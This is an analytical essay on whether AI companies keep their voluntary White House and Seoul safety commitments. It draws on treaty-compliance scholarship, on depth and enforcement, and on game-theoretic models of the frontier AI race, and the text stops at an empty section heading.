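# Voluntary AI safety commitments: whether companies keep them, and whether keeping them shows real cooperation

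## What AI companies promised at the White House and in Seoul

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies make, usually to a government, about how they will test, protect and release their AI systems. No law requires them to make these promises. The two best-known sets are the White House commitments, which companies began making to the US government in July 2023, and the Seoul commitments, which companies made to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A few jurisdictions have since begun to turn some of these practices into law, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts to manage the models' risks were still voluntary.

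### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The document they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. In plain words, each company undertook to:

1. Red-team its models for every major public release, using its own staff and outside experts. Red-teaming means searching a system on purpose for weaknesses and for ways to misuse it, often by hunting for inputs that make it misbehave. The companies agreed to give special attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
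2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for developing common standards.
3. Protect the weights of models it has not released. Weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that a model acquires in training and that hold its abilities, so a thief who copies the file has in effect copied the model. The promise includes restricting access to staff whose jobs need it and running a programme to detect insider threats.
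4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop ways of showing users that audio or images came from AI, such as a watermark (a hidden pattern in the file), and a tool for checking whether a given piece came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities and limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on fairness. A common vehicle for this is a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and safety features.
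7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support education about AI.

Some of these promises are much more specific than others. Anyone can look up whether a company runs a bounty programme. It is much harder to say what would count as breaking the seventh promise, in which the companies "commit generally" to things like empowering their trust and safety teams, or the second, which only requires them to "work toward" sharing information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the wording too vague to score directly, so they split it into 30 narrower yes-or-no questions.

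Ee and O'Brien (2023) noted two gaps in the promises in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The watermarking promise leaves out text, even though the leading systems mostly produced text, and nothing ties the results of red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway, and still have kept the first promise as written.

The promise about weights protects only those that a company wants to keep secret. Meta publishes the weights of some of its models for anyone to download and modify. Paul Scharre called this omission "a gaping hole" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Meta had just released its Llama 2 model, and a version without the safeguards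 appeared online within a day.

### Which companies, and which models

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Cohere and Stability develop models, but Nvidia is best known for chips, Adobe for design software and Scale AI for supplying training data. Apple was the last to join, in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024), bringing the total to 16.

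The scope clause, which states which models the promises cover, set a different threshold for the first seven companies than for the next eight. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. As Tim Fist observed in the CNAS commentary, this excluded any model no more powerful than GPT-4. A company that released a slightly weaker model that autumn had therefore not promised to red-team it or report on it.

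Such a clause would have required very little of the September group, since few of those companies looked likely to overtake OpenAI. The revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the best one the signatory has produced, so even a modest model counts if it beats the company's earlier ones. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is not covered, however many people use it.

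The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model released since, because nearly all are better than GPT-4 was then. If it refers to the day of each release, the clause covers only a model that is better than all its rivals on that day. Anyone accusing a company of a breach (a failure to do what a commitment requires while it is in force) has to pick a reading first. The clause does not affect promises that mention no particular models, such as the one on societal research.

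In the fact sheet for 21 July, which the policy archive AGORA preserves as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise to test "their AI systems before their release", without limiting the promise to particular systems.

The September text is also looser in places. Red-teaming now has to be consistent with "contractual obligations", so a company's agreements with its customers or suppliers can narrow what it tests. Companies need to address the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. This limit makes some sense, since an image generator doesn't need all the tests a chatbot does, but it lets the company decide which dangers are relevant.

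In both versions, the companies intend the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened. President Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

Ten months after the first White House meeting, the UK and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, the successor to one at Bletchley Park in England. On the opening day, 21 May 2024, they announced promises from 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists several from outside the United States, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates,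 and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Counting those four, 26 companies have signed the White House promises, the Seoul promises or both, and ten of them have signed both.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both sets | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
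| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

The Seoul text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens by repeating all eight White House promises in shortened form. Companies that had not made those promises to the White House, such as Elon Musk's xAI, therefore took on much the same list in Seoul. The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas the White House promises of July 2023 did not cover models that only matched them.

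The Seoul commitments added a procedure for severe risks. Each signatory agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds, the levels of risk or capability it would regard as intolerable without further safeguards, and to explain how it will keep its models below them. Finally, it must say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. This includes the pause pledge, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold.

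The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks showing how they were doing all this. A safety framework is a company's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes examples of the thresholds companies use. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy is to withhold such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat would reach the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI would need safeguards even while developing it.

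The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new signatories were added on 7 February. Read literally, the deadline gave any newcomer without a framework three days to produce one.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the pause pledge as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to release. It is the most demanding promise in either text, and it links testing to release, which the White House promises do not. But its strength depends on the risk thresholds, which each company sets for itself. Companies are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the thresholds. Each company also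 judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. A company that set very high thresholds could keep the pledge without ever delaying a product.

The remaining paragraphs are less demanding. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, and to assign staff and resources to this work. They will tell the public how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models and whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

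### Nobody to check, and nothing to pay

Neither set of commitments has a monitor or a penalty. Wang and colleagues regard this as a basic design flaw in the White House commitments, because the companies made public promises but nobody created a way to follow up or report the results to the public. In 2023, Fist had asked for a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, especially on security, where doing something on paper can be very different from doing it well. In Seoul, the companies agreed to use internal governance to hold themselves to their commitments, which amounts to supervising themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that the companies design the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the terms on their own.

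There is a case for relying on voluntary commitments, at least for a while. Wang and colleagues grant that they let companies try different methods and use the same approach in several countries, without arranging everything around legal risk. The Biden administration called the White House commitments a "bridge to government action". In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Governments have nevertheless kept using voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"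 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Even if someone with full access to a company's records found that it had kept every promise, the company would have done some of those things anyway. Training a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so a company had a strong commercial reason to guard the weights, as Fist pointed out at the time. OpenAI adopted a safety framework in 2023, months before it promised in Seoul to publish one. Wang and colleagues, who score companies on how far public evidence shows them keeping their commitments, want future commitments to come with reports that would clarify whether companies changed their actions at all. Political scientists have similarly worried since the 1990s that states may keep most treaties because most require little. If the same is true of AI companies, a perfect compliance score would be weak evidence of real cooperation.

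## Why high compliance may not mean real cooperation

The worry comes from a 1990s debate about treaties among scholars of law and politics. Both sides accepted that states keep most of their treaties, but they disagreed about why. One side thought states were generally willing to keep their word, and would keep more ambitious treaties too if they had enough help and openness. The other thought states complied mainly because the treaties required so little of them.

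Compliance here means acting as a commitment requires, whatever the cause. For example, a driver whose car can't go faster than the speed limit still complies with it.

### The managerial school

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case for optimism in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments have little time to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule, so a government that has adopted a rule tends to keep following it. A state also need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and years of negotiation let it shape the text and sometimes rethink what its interests are. Officials also feel bound by what their state has signed, and anyone who proposes an open violation has a hard time persuading colleagues.

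They think that when states do fall short, the reason is often an ambiguous rule and seldom deliberate cheating. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When the Nixon administration wanted to hold down imports of Japanese steel, its lawyers devised an arrangement in which the Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. The United States imposed no official quota, so whether it broke the rule is arguable.

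Some states lack the capacity to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and requires members to report how much they consume. Four years later, only about half had fully reported, and most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Circumstances also change, and economies take years to adjust, so a state can be in violation at a given moment while it is on its way to complying.

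If this diagnosis is right, punishment is mostly the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes preferred to settle disputes about what a treaty means, give technical and financial help, make states' conduct visible, and press states to explain themselves until they run out of excuses. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, but this radar was seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. American officials complained for years, and Soviet officials replied that it tracked objects in space. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar.

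The radar case is a good example of patient argument working, though the United States had also tied the radar to progress on future arms agreements, which looks much like a threat. Chayes and Chayes themselves report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. They did not rule out coercion in egregious cases, but they thought that it was costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and that scholars had paid it too much attention.

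Scholars now call this group, which also included Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, the managerial school. Its members put different weight on the claim that states usually comply. Chayes and Chayes called it an assumption that nobody could verify. They asked how one should score Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. Still, the assumption had wide support. In a 1998 review of the field, Beth Simmons noted that even some leading realists, who expect power and self-interest to govern what states do, would admit that compliance was fairly widespread.

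### The school orchestras

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) accepted most of this description but rejected the conclusion. They used a story about school orchestras to explain why.

An orchestra without time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, so counting its mistakes doesn't show whether it rehearses enough. A school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm might count the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. If the orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, and about equally few, she might conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money because she didn't consider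 what they were playing.

In the story, mistakes stand for breaches of a treaty, and rehearsals stand for enforcement, which means any penalty for breaking a commitment, whether a court, a rival or the public imposes it. The difficulty of the music stands for depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

1. States choose their treaties from an enormous range of possible ones.
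2. They rarely put great effort into negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to keep breaking.
3. Where each party would gain by cheating while the others comply, a deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it takes a heavier punishment to hold the treaty together.
4. States that cannot or will not punish one another therefore sign mostly shallow treaties, and their good record on those is poor evidence of how they would treat a deep one.

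Downs and colleagues warn against a selection problem, in which people judge promises in general by the ones that parties chose to make because they were easy to keep. They concluded only that a high average rate of compliance cannot show whether a deep treaty without enforcement would succeed, not that such a treaty must fail.

Chayes and Chayes had already granted much of this. They wrote that no state is bound without its consent, and that parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will follow them, in which case negotiators may settle for looser ones. So both sides think that negotiators fit the treaty to the compliance they expect, but Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful about what a loose treaty can lead to.

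However, states do not always avoid promises they would break. Some have joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them, perhaps to please an audience at home or abroad. The selection that Downs and colleagues describe seems to require parties who expect a breach to harm them, if only through embarrassment. Where breaking a promise has no consequences, parties can sign demanding texts and ignore them, and compliance will be low.

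### Two meanings of depth

The 1996 paper defines depth in two ways. In principle, an agreement is deep if it captures a large share of the benefits that perfect cooperation would bring. But because nobody can say with much confidence what an ideal treaty would achieve, Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far a treaty requires states to depart from a baseline, an estimate of what they would have done without it.

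How far a treaty moves countries from what they would have done without it can differ greatly from how much of the possible benefit it achieves. Suppose two countries would each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant without an agreement. If the best joint outcome is 95 tonnes each, a treaty with a limit of 95 achieves the whole benefit, although it departs from the baseline by only 5 percent. If the best outcome is 20 tonnes each, a limit of 60 departs from the baseline by 40 percent but achieves only half of the worthwhile cuts. Downs and colleagues use departure from the baseline as their practical measure, and acknowledge that it will make cooperation look too shallow wherever little cooperation was possible.

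The baseline is also hard to observe, because it is what would have happened without the agreement. They suggest using either the situation when the parties signed or the trend up to that point. If a country's emissions were already falling by 3 percent a year, a promise to cut them by 10 percent over four years looks substantial compared with the level at signing, but the country could keep it just by continuing the trend.

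Negotiations before a treaty also make its depth harder to estimate. The first international conference on the ozone layer met in 1977, eight years before the first ozone treaty. If Chayes and Chayes are right that such talks change what governments want, the baseline on the day of signing already includes some of the effect of negotiating the treaty. An estimate that starts from that day will understate the treaty's depth.

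A treaty's depth can change while its text stays the same. When the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, neither superpower had the technology or the money for a major missile defence system, so promising not to build one changed little about what they would have done. As the technology improved, the same text ruled out more of what they could build. Downs and colleagues would expect this to have put the treaty under growing strain, and they think it did. The Reagan administration, which wanted defences in space, tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow tests of them.

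### How much punishment a deeper treaty needs

The link between depth and punishment comes from a model of two countries that trade over many periods. Each sets a tariff, a tax on imports. Interest groups reward each government for protecting local producers, so each prefers to set a high tariff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cut their tariffs than if neither does. This is a mixed-motive game, in which all gain if all keep an agreement, but each gains more by breaking it while the others keep it. The simplest version is the prisoner's dilemma.

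In the model, both tariffs stand at 100 percent without an agreement. The two governments can agree to cut them by any amount, and either can later cheat by a little or a lot. If one does, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A government considering cheating has to compare one period of extra gain with the losses that follow. Later losses count for less, so the model multiplies them by a discount factor of 0.95 for each period of delay, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

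The general condition is that a pledge holds if the one-time gain from breaking it is no more than the discounted sum of the later losses. Let G be the extra gain from cheating for one period, L the loss in each period of punishment, δ the discount factor, and T the number of periods that the punishment lasts. The pledge holds if

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment, about 7.6 for ten, and 19 for a punishment that never ends. A government that could gain more from cheating than 19 times what it would lose in each period of punishment would therefore cheat, however long the threatened punishment.

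In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of two periods at the old tariffs to deter cheating. Even a threat to restore the old tariffs permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, however much the two countries might gain from it.

The limit exists because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In a quadratic approximation in an appendix to the paper, each government's gain from cheating rises with the square of the tariff cut, while the treaty's benefit at first rises roughly in proportion to the cut. Doubling a small cut therefore about doubles what each government would lose if the agreement broke down, but quadruples what each could gain by cheating.

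The 37.19 percent figure depends on the payoffs the model assumes and on how patient the parties are, so it is not an estimate for real trade treaties. With a discount factor of 0.8, the sum for endless punishment falls from 19 to 4, so parties who care less about the future can support only shallower agreements.

The punishment must set the cheater back by at least as much as it gained, but it doesn't have to be fair or match what the victims lost. No central authority is needed, because rivals can retaliate, governments can withdraw cooperation on another matter, and domestic courts can apply a treaty as law. Downs and colleagues agreed with most of the managerial school that such decentralized methods probably work best.

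The condition also assumes that the other side notices a breach. If it detects only half of all breaches, the expected loss from punishment is half as large. Openness makes punishment more effective, but if there is no punishment, that loss is zero even when detection is certain. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, partly answer this by arguing that discovery can itself deter cheating because it reduces the expected gain. That seems right where cheating brings a benefit only if it stays secret, but it is much less convincing for a tariff, which benefits the government that imposes it even though everyone can see it.

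### When breaking a promise gains nothing

All this assumes that parties gain by cheating, and sometimes they don't. In a coordination game, each party wants to do whatever the others are doing. When a country switches to driving on the same side of the road as its neighbours, the change is large, but afterwards no driver has any reason to switch back. Such an agreement is deep, in that it departs from the baseline, but it needs hardly any enforcement.

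Downs and colleagues acknowledged that their argument "fizzles" if mixed-motive games matter much less in practice than game theorists suppose. They did not try to show directly how common such games are, because nobody can observe what states really want. Xinyuan Dai later observed that one simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had shaped much of the work on international institutions since the mid-1980s, even though institutions monitor compliance in very different ways. This gives some reason to suspect that scholars saw the dilemma in more cases than it fits.

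Chayes and Chayes also argued that scholars had overestimated free-riding. Following the economist Mancur Olson, they noted that a state will keep contributing to a shared benefit, whatever the others do, if its own share is worth more than its contribution. This is true, but it supports their case less than it first appears to, because such a state would probably have contributed without a treaty. By the baseline measure, its promise is therefore shallow.

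New technology, prices and ideas can also remove the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues even said that such changes had produced more cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They still preferred to study enforcement because, they argued, governments know more about how to punish a breach than about how to change prices or beliefs. That is a reasonable guide to policy, but they concede that deep cooperation can arise without enforcement.

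### What the treaties show

If the managerial school were right, there should be many treaties under which states greatly changed their behavior with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues looked for them among US arms agreements since 1945. Several, such as the Outer Space Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty, kept major weapons out of places where neither superpower had cost-effective plans to put them.

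The two SALT agreements of the 1970s covered missiles that both sides were building, but they let much of that building continue. The first froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had none under construction, the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started, and both could add missiles on submarines. SALT II required significant cuts in launchers or bombers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of whether either side would have accepted a real reduction.

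Later agreements are harder to reconcile with this argument. The INF treaty of 1987 required the elimination of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles in Europe, and the START treaty of 1991 cut warheads by 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admitted that both treaties counted as deep by the researchers' own measure, but then questioned the measure because the Soviet system whose behaviour they used as the baseline no longer existed. This reply is awkward because the Soviet Union still existed when it signed both treaties, and changing the baseline afterwards makes it possible to explain away almost any counterexample.

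The threat of retaliation may still enforce an agreement that has no formal penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other could respond to a dramatic breach with one of its own. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that this expectation played an important role in compliance with some US-Soviet agreements.

The Montreal Protocol is more contested. It required members to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by 2000. But Downs and colleagues cite research by Scott Barrett, and by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, which concluded that the treaty largely formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily. They add that most of the reductions came before ratification.

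Chayes and Chayes describe the same history as a gradual commitment. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations. States agreed only to cooperate on research, exchange information and harmonise policies as far as their means allowed. As scientists came to agree that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments adopted the 50 percent cut in 1987 and a complete phase-out in 1990. On this view, a shallow agreement can be useful because it helps states learn about a problem and get used to dealing with it together. This example doesn't show how often shallow agreements grow deeper, but measuring depth in 1985 would have missed whatever the Vienna Convention contributed.

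Neither version settles the matter. Producers who expect a ban may stop making a chemical before the ban takes effect, so early cuts could have been a result of the negotiations. Governments might also have acted without a treaty, based on the same science that persuaded the negotiators. And agreements that start with loose terms do not always lead to deeper cooperation. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect that sea, won general support by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

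Trade gives a clearer test, because the rules became stricter over several decades. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s deepened the commitments and removed the veto. Rulings then took effect unless every member rejected them, and the winner could retaliate if the loser neither changed its policy nor provided compensation. Downs and colleagues believe that states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement. The two did arrive together, which fits their argument but doesn't by itself show that stronger enforcement made the deeper commitments possible.

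Downs and colleagues thought that governments had put up with weak penalties for so long because political leaders wanted them. In a recession, an industry may offer a government so much political support in return for protection that breaking the rules is worth it, and every leader can foresee being in that position. So they set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when they really want to. One way around this is to admit only states that will rarely need to cheat, which may be why many deep agreements have few members.

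### Why parties break their promises

Breaches are in some ways better evidence than compliance. Even if states sign few treaties that tempt them to cheat, those few should produce more than their share of the breaches. States' choice of which treaties to sign therefore distorts a sample of breaches less than a sample of treaties. If the managerial school is right, self-interest should rarely be the cause of a breach in either sample.

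The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, was exceptionally ambitious for its time and had many compliance problems. Some of these problems arose because the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so Japan could argue about what it had built on its Pacific islands. But the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Ambiguous wording does not explain understating a ship's size by that much, and technical assistance would not have prevented it.

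Downs and colleagues said they picked such cases because they were prominent counterexamples. The cases refute any claim that self-interest plays no real part in breaches. But they cannot show how often it does, so they don't refute Chayes and Chayes, who had only called deliberate violation infrequent.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. Compliance was hard to check, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it could not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect.

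Chayes and Chayes credited the rule's design and openness, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues credited the penalty, since ports could now detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and a single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. The new rule made cheating both easier to see and more expensive, so the case cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that a costly rule can achieve near-perfect compliance, and it is hard to believe that inspection alone would have achieved this if ships that failed could still sail.

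### Compliance and effectiveness

A treaty can also fail when every member complies with it. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept within its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000) uses the same example in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. The quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so they changed almost nothing. Compliance may also have been lower than it appeared, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.

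Raustiala separates compliance from effectiveness, which is the degree to which a rule produces desired changes in behaviour. Effectiveness could also be defined more broadly, as whether the rule solved the underlying problem, but Raustiala prefers the narrower definition because so many other things affect a problem like pollution.

A country can comply with a treaty by accident, without the treaty changing what it does. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, factories closed, pollution fell, and the new governments were in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that the Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases from 1990, before the collapse, so Russia had made huge reductions before it did anything to comply. Raustiala expected the compliance to disappear if the former Soviet economies recovered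 without changing how they produced things.

A demanding rule that parties only partly obey can change more than an easy one they fully obey. Los Angeles struggled for decades to meet the air quality standards of the US Clean Air Act, and failed. But it had once exceeded the ozone limit on as many as 180 days a year, and in 1999 the federal estimate was under 60. Other things may have contributed, but few people would say that the law had no effect.

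| | Little desired change in behaviour | Substantial desired change |
|---|---|---|
| High compliance | Whaling quotas | Separate ballast tanks on oil tankers |
| Low compliance | Mediterranean Plan | Clean Air Act in Los Angeles |

Raustiala's distinction supports Downs and colleagues' main point that a high rate of compliance may reflect only a low standard. But it also shows the limits of measuring depth, as they do, by what the text requires. In Los Angeles, the text required far more than the city delivered. To find out what a rule achieved, one has to compare what people did with the baseline, whether or not they met the standard.

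In the essay *Against Compliance*, the political scientist Lisa Martin went further, arguing that researchers who want to know whether international institutions matter should study their effects on behaviour instead of using compliance as a substitute. This is sound advice about causes, but giving up the concept of compliance altogether would go too far. Other parties decide whether to complain or retaliate based on whether someone has broken the agreement, and a threat to punish a breach cannot deter anyone until they know what counts as one. Chayes and Chayes had defended compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, as long as the two are not confused. The approximation is better when a rule goes well beyond existing practice than when it repeats what parties already do.

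A rule's effect is hard to measure directly because that requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. Occasionally a change in the law provides a comparison. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. Most drivers had been keeping to a sensible speed for their own reasons, and the old limit had restrained only a small minority. Counting the drivers who obeyed the limit could not have shown how few of them it restrained.

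## Does a theory about states fit companies?

In a treaty, states make promises to each other. A company that signed the White House or Seoul commitments made its promise to a government, and mostly owed nothing to the rivals that signed the same text. The companies are therefore playing two games at once, which give them different reasons to keep their word. One is a race, in which each company wants to be ahead but a disaster would hurt them all. The other is a bargain, in which companies offer restraint to a government that might otherwise regulate them. Downs and colleagues modelled something close to the race, while several economists have used the bargain to explain corporate self-regulation.

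### Do the racers want an agreement?

The theory applies to mixed-motive games, and whether the AI race is one depends on how dangerous the companies think it is.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show why. In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development. Each gets 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. A player scores higher by being unsafe whatever the other does, as with cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. But here two unsafe players also score higher than two safe ones, so neither would want an agreement to be safe. Game theorists call this a Deadlock game.

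The dilemma appears only when the risk from unsafe play builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is better for both only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. With these payoffs, a company that put that chance at 5 percent would have no reason of its own to want mutual restraint. If it signed a safety pledge anyway, it would do so for the sake of the government or the public.

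In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without any government. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed pace slower than the companies' top speed. Once the leading company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

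Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. Slowing to match safety would cut that growth by 2 percentage points. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year, both companies are better off holding back together.

That doesn't mean either company will hold back. When the risk is low, mutual racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither company can gain by changing only its own plan). At intermediate levels, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and when the risk is high, it is the only one.

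A pledge would mean something different at each level of risk. At low risk, the companies would break it unless someone outside the race punished them. At high risk, they would have held back anyway, so the pledge is shallow by the baseline measure. A pledge could matter most at intermediate risk, where each company is willing to hold back if it expects the other to, and a believable promise might create that expectation.

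*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, three companies go through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each considers only its own loss, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Without a common rule, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and much of the benefit is lost.

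Gan takes the scenario's 18 months and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies would race that hard.

A high risk stops the race in one model and not in the other, partly because each company in Gan's model picks a fixed share of its computing power for research and cannot respond when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies watch each other and adjust. The treaty theory depends on such responses, so how well it fits the AI race depends partly on how much the companies can see of one another's work. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

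They also recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. We would expect such statements from companies in a mixed-motive game, where everyone prefers joint restraint to a race. But the statements also help the companies in the bargain with a government, so they are only modest evidence of what the companies privately want.

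### How much the future has to count

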